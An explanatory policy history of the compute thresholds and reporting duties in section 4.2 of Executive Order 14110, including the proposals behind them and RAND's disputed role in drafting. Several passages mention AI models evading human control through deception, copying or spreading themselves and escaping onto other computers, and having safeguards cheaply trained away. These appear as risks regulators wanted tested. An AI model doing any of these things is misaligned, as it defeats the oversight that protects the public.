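On September 19, six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate homeland security subcommittee. Alstott had worked on technology policy at the White House and the National Security Council, and RAND's own part in drafting the order later drew press attention. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six recommendations:

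1. Companies should report large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to the government. Operators should secure these clusters and check the identity of anyone running a computation big enough to train a powerful AI model.
2. Developers of powerful models should protect them from theft and leaks during and after training. This duty could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and should cover the people who handle the hardware as well as those who handle the code.
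3. Independent assessors should check whether these models threaten national security, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. They would do so before training, at regular intervals during it and again before release, and could hold back an unsafe model until its developer had fixed the problems.
4. The government should create a legal safe harbor in which companies and agencies can tell each other about safety and security problems.
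5. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, should have to check who their customers are.
6. Those who make genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, should have to screen it for sequences that could be used in a pathogen.

Matheny wanted companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, whereas Alstott wanted developers to secure models trained with more than that and submit them to outside assessment. Alstott applied the reporting requirement to computing clusters instead. The third recommendation would have given the government a way to stop a release.

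Alstott's cluster threshold was ten times higher than Matheny's and fits the training threshold better, since 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under a year. Ten thousand H100s have a combined peak of about 10^19 operations per second, and the order set its reporting threshold for clusters ten times higher than that.

The number appeared only in Alstott's written testimony. According to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), he told the senators that the security duties could apply to models "several times larger than any AI system made today", but didn't say how to measure size. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations and doubted that either house of Congress could turn them into a detailed bill. He thought someone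 should be put in charge who could hire the necessary experts.

Alstott's case for acting quickly relied heavily on the threat of biological weapons. In written testimony, Alstott stated that existing models could already help nonstate actors carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about this, Alstott said there was a risk but that RAND was still trying to measure it, by comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, was less worried about chatbots because the information was already easy to find, and thought other measures, such as screening DNA orders, were probably more urgent. The witnesses agreed that the technology should be watched closely, but they had no results showing that danger increased sharply at any particular amount of compute.

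### Was 10^26 really several times larger than GPT-4?

Alstott's written testimony describes 10^26 operations as several times larger than any AI system made before. OpenAI had not published the training compute of GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 4.5 times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 actually used twice the estimate, the threshold was still more than double its compute, although "several times" would then be a stretch. Anderljung and colleagues had written more cautiously that 10^26 FLOP was perhaps more than any model had used so far.

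The order's threshold was far above the compute used for existing models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published the same month, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested starting lower, at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Cloud companies would have to check a customer's identity before the customer reached the threshold, but would not have to look at the customer's data. They already bill customers by the hour, so they can easily work out how much compute each has used.

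The table compares the proposals that gave a compute level, using 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP as GPT-4's training compute and assuming 16-bit arithmetic where the source counts bits.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Threshold | Multiple of GPT-4 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19 | Matheny | 10^27 bit operations | 2.8 | Reporting training runs |
| June 22 | Matheny | 10^26 operations | 4.5 | Reporting training runs |
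| July 6 | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 FLOP | 4.5 | Example of a trigger or exemption |
| July 20 | Fist and colleagues | 10^27 bit operations | 2.8 | Identifying next-generation models |
| September 19 | Alstott | 10^26 operations | 4.5 | Security and outside assessment |
| October | *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* | Compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2 | About 1 | Identity checks on cloud customers |

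*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the order's threshold arbitrary. It was arbitrary as a measure of danger, since none of these documents shows that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, but it made more sense as a way to cover the next generation of models while leaving out existing ones. At the growth rate Epoch had measured, the largest training runs would grow 4.5 times in about a year. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 from the start, and one of 10^27 might not have applied to anyone for several years. That made 10^26 the obvious power of ten for a government that wanted advance notice without regulating products already on sale.

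### Licenses and voluntary commitments

Some proposals used other criteria to decide which models to regulate. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses of companies that broke the safety rules. He also called for safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and for independent audits of companies' compliance.

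Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked how to decide which models would need a license. He said that a compute threshold would be the easiest method and that the government might have to lower it as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the line by what models could do, even though this would be harder. For example, a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents might need a license. Altman was therefore open to a compute threshold before anyone had publicly proposed 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also lists AI labs among the supporters of compute thresholds.

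A threshold based on capability is closer to what regulators care about, and it would still work if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with little compute. It suits a license to release a model, because testers can examine the finished product. It works much less well for a license to train one, because the developer would have to know the model's capabilities before training it. This difficulty led Anderljung and colleagues to consider compute.

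On July 21, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have both employees and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies, including NVIDIA and IBM, joined in September.

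Where the commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. *Frontier AI Regulation* had noted that some of its authors preferred a similar approach, defining frontier development as work that pushed beyond existing capabilities. They suggested that a regulator could do this by covering models that used more compute than any already in use.

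The White House didn't include a measurement like that. The commitments left each company to judge whether its new model was more powerful overall than GPT-4, which is hard to judge when a model writes better code but is worse at languages. They also didn't cover new models that only matched GPT-4, even if their developers had tested them carelessly. A number such as 10^26 avoids the argument over what "more powerful" means, and officials can use records of chips and training time to check whether a model exceeds it. The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

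## What the order required of companies

The July commitments left each company to judge which of its models were powerful enough to be covered. In October, section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) added a reporting requirement, with numerical thresholds that companies could check for themselves. The section fills less than three of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Much of the rest concerns jobs, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.

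Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters. The order itself did not oblige anyone to file a report. The department started with surveys, and in September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

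The section relies on the Defense Production Act for its authority. It presents the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. That wording ties the reporting duty to the Act's main subject, whether industry can supply what the country needs. Critics later disputed that the Act authorized such a requirement.

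### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The duties on developers concern "dual-use foundation models". Section 3 of the order defines such a model by five features:

1. It learns from broad data.
2. It generally learns by self-supervision, which means finding patterns in data that nobody has labeled, for example by predicting the next word.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
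4. It works across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for a non-expert to build or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception or concealment. Paul Scharre of CNAS called all three somewhat speculative, but added that the best models of the time already showed early signs of these abilities. His comments appeared in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes published three days after the signing.

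A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities. According to Scharre's note, this is because someone who has the finished model can often train the safeguards away for a few hundred dollars, while training a foundation model can cost tens of millions.

A developer can check the first four features against its own plans. The fifth, which matters most, depends on tests of the finished model and a judgment about what counts as a serious risk, so two companies with similar models could reach different answers in good faith.

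### What developers had to report

The reporting requirement applied to any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. These companies had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis", so a single notice at the start of training would not have been enough.

Companies had to report any current or planned training or development, along with the physical and digital security around it. The security was meant to protect the integrity of the training process, since a sophisticated attacker who got in could tamper with the model.

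Each company also had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how it protected them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. If a company publishes its weights, anyone can possess them, so a report on who has them is nearly meaningless. Section 4.2 has no separate rule for that case.

Last, companies had to report the results of red-teaming, which the order defines as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by people who act as its adversaries. They also had to describe what they had done in response, such as changes that made the model do better on the same tests. The tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST had 270 days to write it, until July 26, 2024, almost six months after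 the reporting requirement was due to start.

For the months in between, the order listed what companies should include. They had to share the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
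- whether it could copy or spread itself

The third subject is so broad that it could cover almost any model with access to a web browser. The fourth resembles the test for self-copying that Sam Altman had suggested to senators in May.

### Three default numbers

Section 4.2 sets numerical thresholds for general models, for biology models and for computing clusters.

| Subject of the report | Default threshold | What the number measures |
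|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Total arithmetic in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations | Total arithmetic in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with networking of over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second | Theoretical maximum speed |

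These numbers were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The order told the secretary to do this after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update the conditions regularly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the secretary's discretion as broad. Commerce could have chosen a different kind of test, such as a score on a set of dangerous tasks.

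Scharre saw the updating power as an answer to the common criticism that AI moves too fast for any fixed compute threshold to stay useful. But the order gives no schedule for updates and no indication of whether the thresholds should go up or down. Heim and Koessler recommended that officials review the thresholds at least every couple of months, which would be a demanding pace for a department that had to consult four other agencies first.

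According to Scharre, administration officials said they had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP to capture future systems and leave out existing ones. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported to be above it. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 already covered several models. But the order also covered plans, so a company could have to report to the government well before any model above 10^26 existed.

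The order defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and its definition of an integer operation also includes assignments. In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name, and engineers don't normally count it as arithmetic. Read literally, the definition would give a training run a higher total than the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. Section 4.2 also doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts toward the total. These ambiguities would have mattered mainly to a company planning a run near the threshold, such as one of 9 × 10^25 operations.

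### The gap between the definition and the number

The order describes the models it covers in two ways, by their dangerous abilities in section 3 and by their training compute in section 4.2. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats the compute threshold as the only test that applied to general-purpose models until Commerce wrote its own. Under that threshold, a company had to report only if its model passed 10^26 FLOP.

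The duties seem to have covered even harmless models above the threshold, because the default applied to "any model" trained with more compute than that. A lawyer could argue that harmless models were exempt because the duties fell on developers of "potential dual-use foundation models", but the word "potential" suggests that the government wanted reports before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

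On the first reading, the threshold excluded some models that fit the definition. Suppose a company had trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, about as much as leaked information suggested for GPT-4, and then found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The model would have fit the definition in section 3 almost word for word, but the company would have had no duty to report it. The government could have fixed this by changing the technical conditions, but that would have taken time.

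The thresholds also covered models that did not fit the definition. A company with a harmless model above 10^26 operations had to report it, and would presumably have used the report to explain why it was harmless. A clearer example is a model trained only on protein sequences. It lacks two of the five features, because its training data is not broad and it is useful in only one field, but the lower biological threshold could still cover it.

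The requirement that a model have tens of billions of parameters made no practical difference at the higher threshold of 10^26 operations, since smaller models are trained with far fewer operations than that.

Companies had to report planned training, but the default thresholds applied to any model that "was trained" with more than the stated amount of computing power. Under a literal reading, no model would have crossed a threshold until its training was nearly over, which would have made the duty to report plans pointless. The sensible reading is that a company had to report once it planned a run that large.

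### Large computing clusters

Separately, any company, other organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they were training a model. The government could have used these reports to identify who was able to train a very large model, in addition to the developers who reported doing so.

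Under the default definition, a cluster's machines must be in a single data center. They must be connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly. The connection can be "transitive", so two machines count as connected if the link runs through others. The cluster must also have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

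A cluster at this threshold could train a reportable model in roughly a month. At full speed, it would finish 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 percent utilization, it would take about 29 days. Tim Fist, who had worked on two of the earlier threshold proposals, assumed 30 percent utilization in the CNAS notes and got about 40 days.

The number of chips this takes depends on the format of the arithmetic, which the order doesn't specify. A capacity of 10^20 operations per second requires about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast. Fist's estimate of around 50,000 state-of-the-art chips matches the 8-bit speed. "Theoretical maximum" seems to refer to the fastest format a chip supports, and a careful owner would have assumed so. At 40 percent utilization, 50,500 H100s would take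 58 days to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training at the time, compared with 29 days in 8-bit.

Both figures are far above what outside experts had suggested. Matheny's example was 1,000 chips and Alstott's was 10,000. Fist estimated that the order's figure was around three times the capacity OpenAI had probably used to train GPT-4. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which have a combined 8-bit peak of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the threshold.

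An owner could therefore stay below the cluster threshold and still train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Training would just take longer, as Fist pointed out. On 16,000 H100s it would take about six months. An owner could also split the chips between two data centers, since the definition counted each site separately. Neither option made much difference to an American developer, who would still have to report the model.

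Section 4.2 also gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Companies abroad that resold American cloud services would have to report such customers too. Within 180 days, the secretary was also to propose rules requiring these resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Biden based these requirements on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for national emergencies, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

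American firms had at least 70 percent of the world's cloud market, according to Fist, so the cloud provisions could have shown the government a good deal of AI development abroad. But by default, a cloud report was required only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign developer could avoid being reported by renting a smaller cluster and training for longer. The secretary had the power to change these conditions too, and could have closed the gap by dropping the cluster requirement.

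### The lower threshold for biology

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, was a thousand times lower than the general one. Section 4.2 doesn't explain the difference, but there are two likely reasons.

One reason for the lower threshold is that some specialized models can help design new biological agents, including viruses, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains, although similar models also help researchers develop vaccines and cancer treatments. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* took the lower threshold as one of several signs that the White House considered biological risk a major part of AI safety. Fist thought the threshold made a lot of sense, since narrow biology models were a fairly clear way for someone to do great harm with AI in the near term. Fist's example was a well-known paper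 about running a system trained to find medicines in reverse. That example doesn't fit the order's wording very well. Models that design small-molecule drugs mostly learn from databases of chemicals, not biological sequences, so the lower threshold would have missed many of them.

The other likely reason is that biology models are much smaller than general ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, developers of the leading biology models used 10^22 operations or more, and over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 threshold. Compute for these models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. The 10^23 threshold was therefore a little above most existing biology models, much as 10^26 was a little above GPT-4.

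Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotech company, had already passed the 10^23 threshold for biological models with xTrimoPGLM-100B, which they trained on protein sequences in the first half of 2023. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, only about twice as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The order probably didn't cover it anyway, because it was a Chinese model finished months before the order was issued.

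In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, using more than 10^24 operations. The company believed this was the most compute anyone had used for a biological model. It was about ten times the biological threshold and 1 percent of the general one. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on proteins' structures and functions as well as their sequences, so its data might not have counted as "primarily" sequence data. It would be strange if adding more biological information meant that the biological threshold no longer applied to a model.

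The word "primarily" left a bigger gap for general models. Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, took more than 10^23 operations to train and learned partly from databases of proteins and genes. Most of its training data was ordinary text, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably didn't cover it. A model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, so all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences could be a minority of its data. Such a model might match or beat a specialized model that had to be reported, but neither threshold would apply to it.

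Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biology. Researchers had established much less about how biology models improve with scale than they had for general models, and data quality seemed to matter more. Specialized tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them could apply to many developers. A run at the biology threshold of 10^23 operations takes about 70,000 H100 chip-hours, which would have cost roughly $460,000 at late-2023 market prices. A well-funded university laboratory could afford that, so one of the best arguments for the general threshold, that only rich companies would ever cross it, doesn't apply to biology.

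Later evidence makes the biological threshold look even weaker. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 update covering 1,196 models, found that universities had produced the vast majority of them. Data availability and quality seemed to limit progress more than compute did, and compute might matter even less for misuse. Only 2.5 percent of the models had a documented risk assessment, so a government had good reason to ask developers about risk, but training compute was a poor way to choose which developers to ask.

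*AI and Biosecurity* (2024) proposed a different test, based partly on training data. Regulators would start with models trained on very large amounts of biological data using very large computing resources, and the paper gave the order's general figure of 10^26 operations as an example. Models that used less compute would also need oversight if their developers had trained them on especially sensitive biological data. This would spare most academic laboratories but still cover small models trained on such data. However, regulators would have to agree on a list of sensitive data and keep it up to date, which is harder than counting operations.

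### What the order did not require

Section 4.2 required companies to report training runs and test results, but it did not require a license or government approval to train or release a model, or order anyone to halt training. A company could report a planned run of 10^26 operations, submit worrying test results, release the model the next day and still comply. Scharre noted that the order did not specify what would happen if officials thought a company's safety measures were inadequate. Alstott had told senators that independent assessors should be able to hold back an unsafe model, and Altman had proposed licenses that an agency could revoke. The order included neither idea, and its requirement to report training runs was much closer to what Matheny had proposed in April.

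The order also did not require companies to test their models or protect the weights. They had to report the results of any relevant red-teaming they had done, and a company that had done none could say so. Summaries are often unclear about this. Heim and Koessler list red-teaming and securing the weights among the order's requirements in their introduction, but conclude in their closer analysis that it mandated only the reports. They expected the reporting requirement to push companies to do both anyway, since few would want to tell a regulator that they had run no tests and had no security plan. That is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a small laboratory that had just crossed the biological threshold.

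The section set no penalty for failing to report, so any penalty would have had to come from the laws it relied on. It also set no deadline for how long before a training run a company had to give notice. Companies had to report to the government but didn't have to publish anything. The government could use the reports to learn what companies were building, but it would have needed some other legal power to stop them.

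## How far outside researchers shaped the order

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, proposed something very close to section 4.2 six months before Biden signed the order, and RAND has confirmed that its researchers advised the government on it. It is harder to establish who wrote which part. Most of the evidence comes from press reports, a senator who opposed the order, and RAND's short statements.

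### Politico's two reports

The first press account, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, came out on October 13, 2023, seventeen days before the signing. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, and at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. On October 17, Fortune (2023) described this as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", which slightly overstated the secrecy, since Politico had found some of the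 fellows on Horizon's own website.

Politico listed no fellow at the White House or the Commerce Department, so the fellowships are weak evidence about the order. Politico's details about RAND are more useful. On April 19, the day Matheny told senators about reporting training runs, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations that eBay's founder set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final.

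Alstott was privately promoting rules for advanced AI five months before he testified, but the order did not include the licensing requirement he wanted.

One of the two main complaints from the network's critics in Politico was that a focus on speculative future dangers would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University both held this view. This didn't happen in the order, at least, since section 4.2 is only a small part of it. The White House text also names the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, as a step to build on.

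Raji also worried that licensing would protect big companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Levine has the better argument for a reporting duty that starts at 10^26 FLOP, because a start-up that can't afford such a training run has nothing to report. Raji's concern applies more to licensing, which can keep new competitors out of the market.

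Politico's second report, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, came out in mid-December. Senator Ted Cruz later summarized it in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Cruz also cited the article for Matheny's statement, days before the signing, that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

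DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) went further, claiming that RAND's work included drafting the final documents. This is probably an exaggeration, because Cruz, who had good reason to play up RAND's role, wrote only of drafts that helped the White House.

### RAND's side

Hiday said in December 2023, in an answer DailyAI quoted, that RAND does research on important topics and then shares it with policymakers. In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson was more specific in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with Matheny's earlier statement, which was about RAND rather than himself. The spokesperson's statement doesn't specify what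 the expertise consisted of, and providing expertise can include drafting. For example, if officials asked an adviser for a workable definition of a computing cluster and pasted the reply into the order, the adviser would have drafted part of it.

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center for biological and emerging-technology risks, told VentureBeat that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone". He said RAND had been giving research to policymakers for decades: "It is literally what we do." He also said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order or known about it, and that its provisions on model weights came from the voluntary commitments the White House had announced in July. Companies had promised in those commitments to protect unreleased weights, so officials did not need RAND to suggest the subject. But Nevo could speak only for his own center,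 and the reports about drafting concerned Alstott, who works in a different one.

RAND manages four federally funded research centers, as Alstott told the Senate, so advising agencies is a large part of its ordinary work. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Politico that government offices need people who understand the technology, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. His argument is a good one, because Section 4.2 has to distinguish total operations from operations per second and specify a network speed, and officials writing it without technical help would probably have made more mistakes than they did.

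But David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the congressional fellows came from, a request the argument doesn't address. It seems reasonable to ask the same of people who supply drafts of an executive order, however good their advice is.

### The grants

In his letter, Cruz put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, while news reports put them at "more than $15 million". The two totals are nearly the same, but they include different grants. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a $5.5 million gift in April 2023 (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*) and a $10.5 million gift that October (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Those two add up to Cruz's $16 million. Politico, writing in October, instead added the April gift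 to a $10 million grant for biosecurity research in May. All three grants total $26 million.

The table also includes grants to CSET, which Matheny led before joining the White House. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the 2019 figure.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching the center | Open Philanthropy |
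| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support | Politico |
| 2022 | Horizon | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows | Politico |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity research | Politico |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school and a China center | Good Ventures |

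Matheny could spend all three gifts to RAND at his discretion. Their stated uses don't include work on the order, although a fund for information that policymakers need could easily cover it. The October gift came in the month the order was signed, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. Matheny was already interested in computing power before the April gift, since he had asked senators in March to consider tracking AI hardware.

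More likely, Open Philanthropy gave money to people whose views it already liked. It said it made the April gift because Matheny's past work at CSET, in the White House and elsewhere had impressed it. The money presumably let RAND put more people on AI policy. That is a kind of influence, but a less direct one than paying for a particular rule.

The personal ties to Anthropic are a fair subject for criticism too. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April and October gifts, sat on Anthropic's board. In September 2023, Matheny joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-person body with the power to choose some of the company's directors. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing AI developers, the policy Alstott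 had been circulating in April, because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition also weakens the theory that RAND was acting on Anthropic's behalf.

### Cruz's letter and the six recommendations

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024. He saw the order as an attempt to control speech, and linked it to RAND's earlier research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. His view doesn't describe section 4.2 well, since none of the four kinds of test named there was about speech. The order's definition of red-teaming supports his view a little more, because it includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

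Senator Cruz asked RAND five questions and wanted answers by September 27, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Among other things, he requested a detailed account of RAND's part in drafting the order and the names of everyone who had worked on it. RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

Cruz's most specific claim in the letter is that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott made to the Senate in September 2023. He supports it only with a footnote in which he tells readers to compare the two documents. The table compares the recommendations with section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security.

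| Alstott's recommendation | Adopted | Weakened | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oversight of large computing clusters | Reporting, at a higher threshold | Identity checks, for foreign cloud customers only | Security requirements for clusters |
| 2. Security for models above 10^26 operations | The number, as a trigger for reports | Developers report their security measures | Any duty to have such measures |
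| 3. Independent assessment of those models | | Developers report their own test results | Outside assessors and the power to hold back a model |
| 4. A safe harbor for sharing safety problems | | | The whole recommendation |
| 5. Identity checks by sellers of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it | | Encouragement, plus a condition on federal research funding | A duty on all sellers |
| 6. Screening of synthetic DNA for pathogens | | Encouragement, plus a condition on federal research funding | A universal duty and a minimum length, such as 50 base pairs |

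Of Alstott's proposals, the order most closely followed the one on reporting clusters, though it set a much higher threshold. Alstott also wanted operators to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. The order applied this only to foreigners who used American cloud services. That provision built on an executive order about foreign hackers renting American computers, issued on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term.

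The order's version of the second and third recommendations restricted developers very little. A company that kept its model weights on a poorly protected server would have violated Alstott's proposed rule, but it could have complied with the order by describing the server accurately. The order told the Energy Department to develop its own tools for testing whether AI could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but it did not require developers to submit their models for those tests.

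Alstott wanted a safe harbor, a protected setting in which companies and agencies could tell each other about problems with their own AI systems. Section 4 doesn't contain one. Its closest provision is an advisory board of experts from companies, universities and government, which would advise the Department of Homeland Security and operators of critical infrastructure on security and on responding to incidents.

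On synthetic DNA, the order told the White House science office to write a framework that would "encourage" sellers to screen both orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy only from sellers that followed it. This requirement binds a university laboratory with a federal grant, but it doesn't stop a private buyer, who seems more worrying, from using a seller that doesn't screen. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test the screening, a step missing from Alstott's list.

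Cruz was wrong that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, though it did deal with most of the subjects on Alstott's list. Matheny's testimony of April 2023 would have been better evidence for Cruz's case, because it is very nearly an outline of the first part of section 4.2.

In another letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz objected to agencies borrowing AI staff from outside organizations to carry out the order. Those staff arrived after Biden had signed it, so they can't have shaped the text. In the Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, particularly Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked there. Cruz cited lobbying,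 a conference in San Francisco and written comments. Some of the Centre's work on American policy was done openly, such as its response to the White House's 2023 request for comments.

### How Buchanan came to the White House

Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House, according to hiring papers that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and used in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). Matheny, who held senior White House jobs from March 2021 to June 2022, recruited him through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits.

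Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in government, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Unlike the Horizon fellows, he was therefore paid with public money, although Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding. The Hewlett Foundation also funded CyberAI, the CSET project he had directed, with a two-year grant of $2 million in November 2019, according to its *Georgetown University* page.

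Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper conceded that ties to CSET don't prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

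The article is about export controls on chips and does not discuss the 2023 order. Still, the documents make it harder to separate outsiders from insiders. Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House, and Matheny and Alstott had worked together there before both moved to RAND in 2022, according to VentureBeat. The next year, officials asked RAND, which their former colleagues had recently joined, for technical help.

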